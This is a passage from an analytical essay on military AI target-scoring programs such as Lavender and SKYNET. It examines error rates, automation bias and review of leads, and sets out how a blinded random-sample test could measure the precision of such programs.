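The most obvious defense of scoring is that people are also unreliable. The analysts in Kabul mistook water for explosives without help from a scoring program, and Baker blames the school strike in Minab on human choices made over many years. Lavender's defenders can add that soldiers who have just lost friends may judge suspects more harshly than software does. These points are true, and a program that made fewer mistakes than people at the same task would be an improvement.

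To compare the program's accuracy with that of analysts, someone would have to give both the same cases and establish independently who the people were. No army has published such a comparison for the selection of human targets. The cases above are individual human errors, so they do not show how often analysts are right.

The number of wrongful deaths also depends on the number of attacks. Suppose analysts build 1,000 cases by hand and get 20% wrong, endangering 200 innocent people. A program that is wrong only 10% of the time but names 37,000 people endangers 3,700. Its lower error rate saves lives only if the army does not use it to attack more people, and the officers in Gaza described a program meant to supply more targets than human analysts could.

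Different people also tend to make different mistakes. One analyst may distrust men with trucks and another men who change phones, and a colleague may catch either error. If a program confuses rescue workers with fighters, it makes that error about every rescue worker in the territory. In *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, an audit of advertising data, Neumann and Tucker found that brokers profiled richer, better-educated people and homeowners more accurately. If something similar holds for wartime records, an average error rate will understate the danger to the poor.

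Armies would normally use people and programs together, which could work better than using either alone. But *Stop Saying "AI"* reviews concerns that decision-support systems may worsen automation bias and action bias, the tendency to act rather than wait. If officers approve whatever the program suggests, they will approve its mistakes too. Some philosophers defend deferring to such systems under certain conditions, the obvious one being that the program has proved more accurate than the officer on the population it is searching.

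### Leads and independent evidence

Defenders also argue that a score is only a lead for analysts to check. Müller thought terrorist searches should work this way, and Just Security thinks the US more likely used programs like SKYNET this way. Leads can still be very valuable when nine in ten are wrong. If Pakistan had 1,000 couriers, the better version of SKYNET would flag about 500 of them and 4,400 other people. If analysts then cleared 95% of the innocent people and kept 90% of the couriers, they would be left with 450 couriers and 220 others, a precision of 67%.

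In that example, the analysts drop 4,230 of 4,900 leads, or 86%. An army that says its scores are only leads could publish the share that analysts reject. A working review must reject most of a list that is mostly wrong, so if analysts approve nearly everyone, either the list is nearly perfect or the review catches few of its errors. The Israeli officer who described himself as "a stamp of approval" was describing a review that, in his experience, rejected almost no one.

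Independent evidence would raise precision further, but it is hard to find. Later evidence may come from the same source as the score or, as in Kabul, seem incriminating only because the person is already under suspicion.

Commercial data sets can also agree without independently confirming each other. According to Truthset, 93% of the matches between addresses and households came from a single provider. When two providers do agree, both may be repeating one mistake, because brokers also buy records from one another. An analyst who finds the same phone in two data sets should first find out whether one came from the other. A person on the ground who knows the phone's owner, and has not heard that he is under suspicion, is a much better check than a third data set.

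### What a valid test would require

Advertising's measures of success are poor, but it offers good models for testing. Truthset took random samples from companies that knew the correct answers and checked that the samples matched the companies' customers. Neumann and colleagues compared purchased audiences with random visitors. A test of a targeting program could follow the same principles.

Testers would first define the group as people who are lawful targets, not everyone with a link to an armed organization. Before any attack, they would draw a random sample from the people flagged at the threshold in use. Testing at a stricter threshold, or only on the highest scores, would overstate accuracy. Testers should also take extra cases from just above the threshold, where errors are likely to be concentrated.

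The investigators should not see the scores or know who was flagged. One way to ensure this is to mix 300 flagged people with 300 unflagged people of the same age, sex and neighborhoods. The unflagged group would also test the investigators' accuracy. If Gaza had 600,000 men of fighting age, then based on the army's own figures, about one unflagged man in 40 was a member of an armed group, so investigators should find seven or eight members among the 300. If they find 60, they are probably mistaking civilians for fighters, and their verdicts on the flagged group are unreliable too.

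Investigators also need evidence that the program did not use, and they must be allowed to leave a case undecided. Suppose they identify 240 of the 300 flagged people as fighters and 30 as civilians, and cannot decide about the other 30. Leaving out the undecided cases gives a precision of 89%. Counting them as civilians, as the rule on doubt requires, gives 80%. The testers should report both figures.

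Even if investigators checked a sample of 300 people and found no mistakes, the true error rate could be as high as 1%. They would need to repeat the test whenever officers lowered the threshold, extended the search to a new area or saw people's behavior change. Breaking the results down by occupation could show whether the program singled out groups such as police or ambulance crews.

This test would measure precision but provide little information about recall, because missed fighters are scattered among a very large number of unflagged people. It would also not count bystander deaths or strikes on the right man at the wrong address. Counting those requires someone to identify the dead, preferably someone outside the unit that carried out the strike. Reporters did this within two weeks of a strike in Kabul.

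The Israeli army had time for such an exercise during the war, since its staff reportedly checked several hundred of Lavender's names about two weeks into the fighting. At ten hours a person, 30 analysts working ten hours a day could investigate 600 people in 20 days. Finding out who the people are is a more serious problem, because there may be no safe way to do it and no equivalent of an internet provider that knows the right answer. But an officer with 20 seconds and a score cannot tell whether someone is a fighter if investigators with ten hours for each person cannot.
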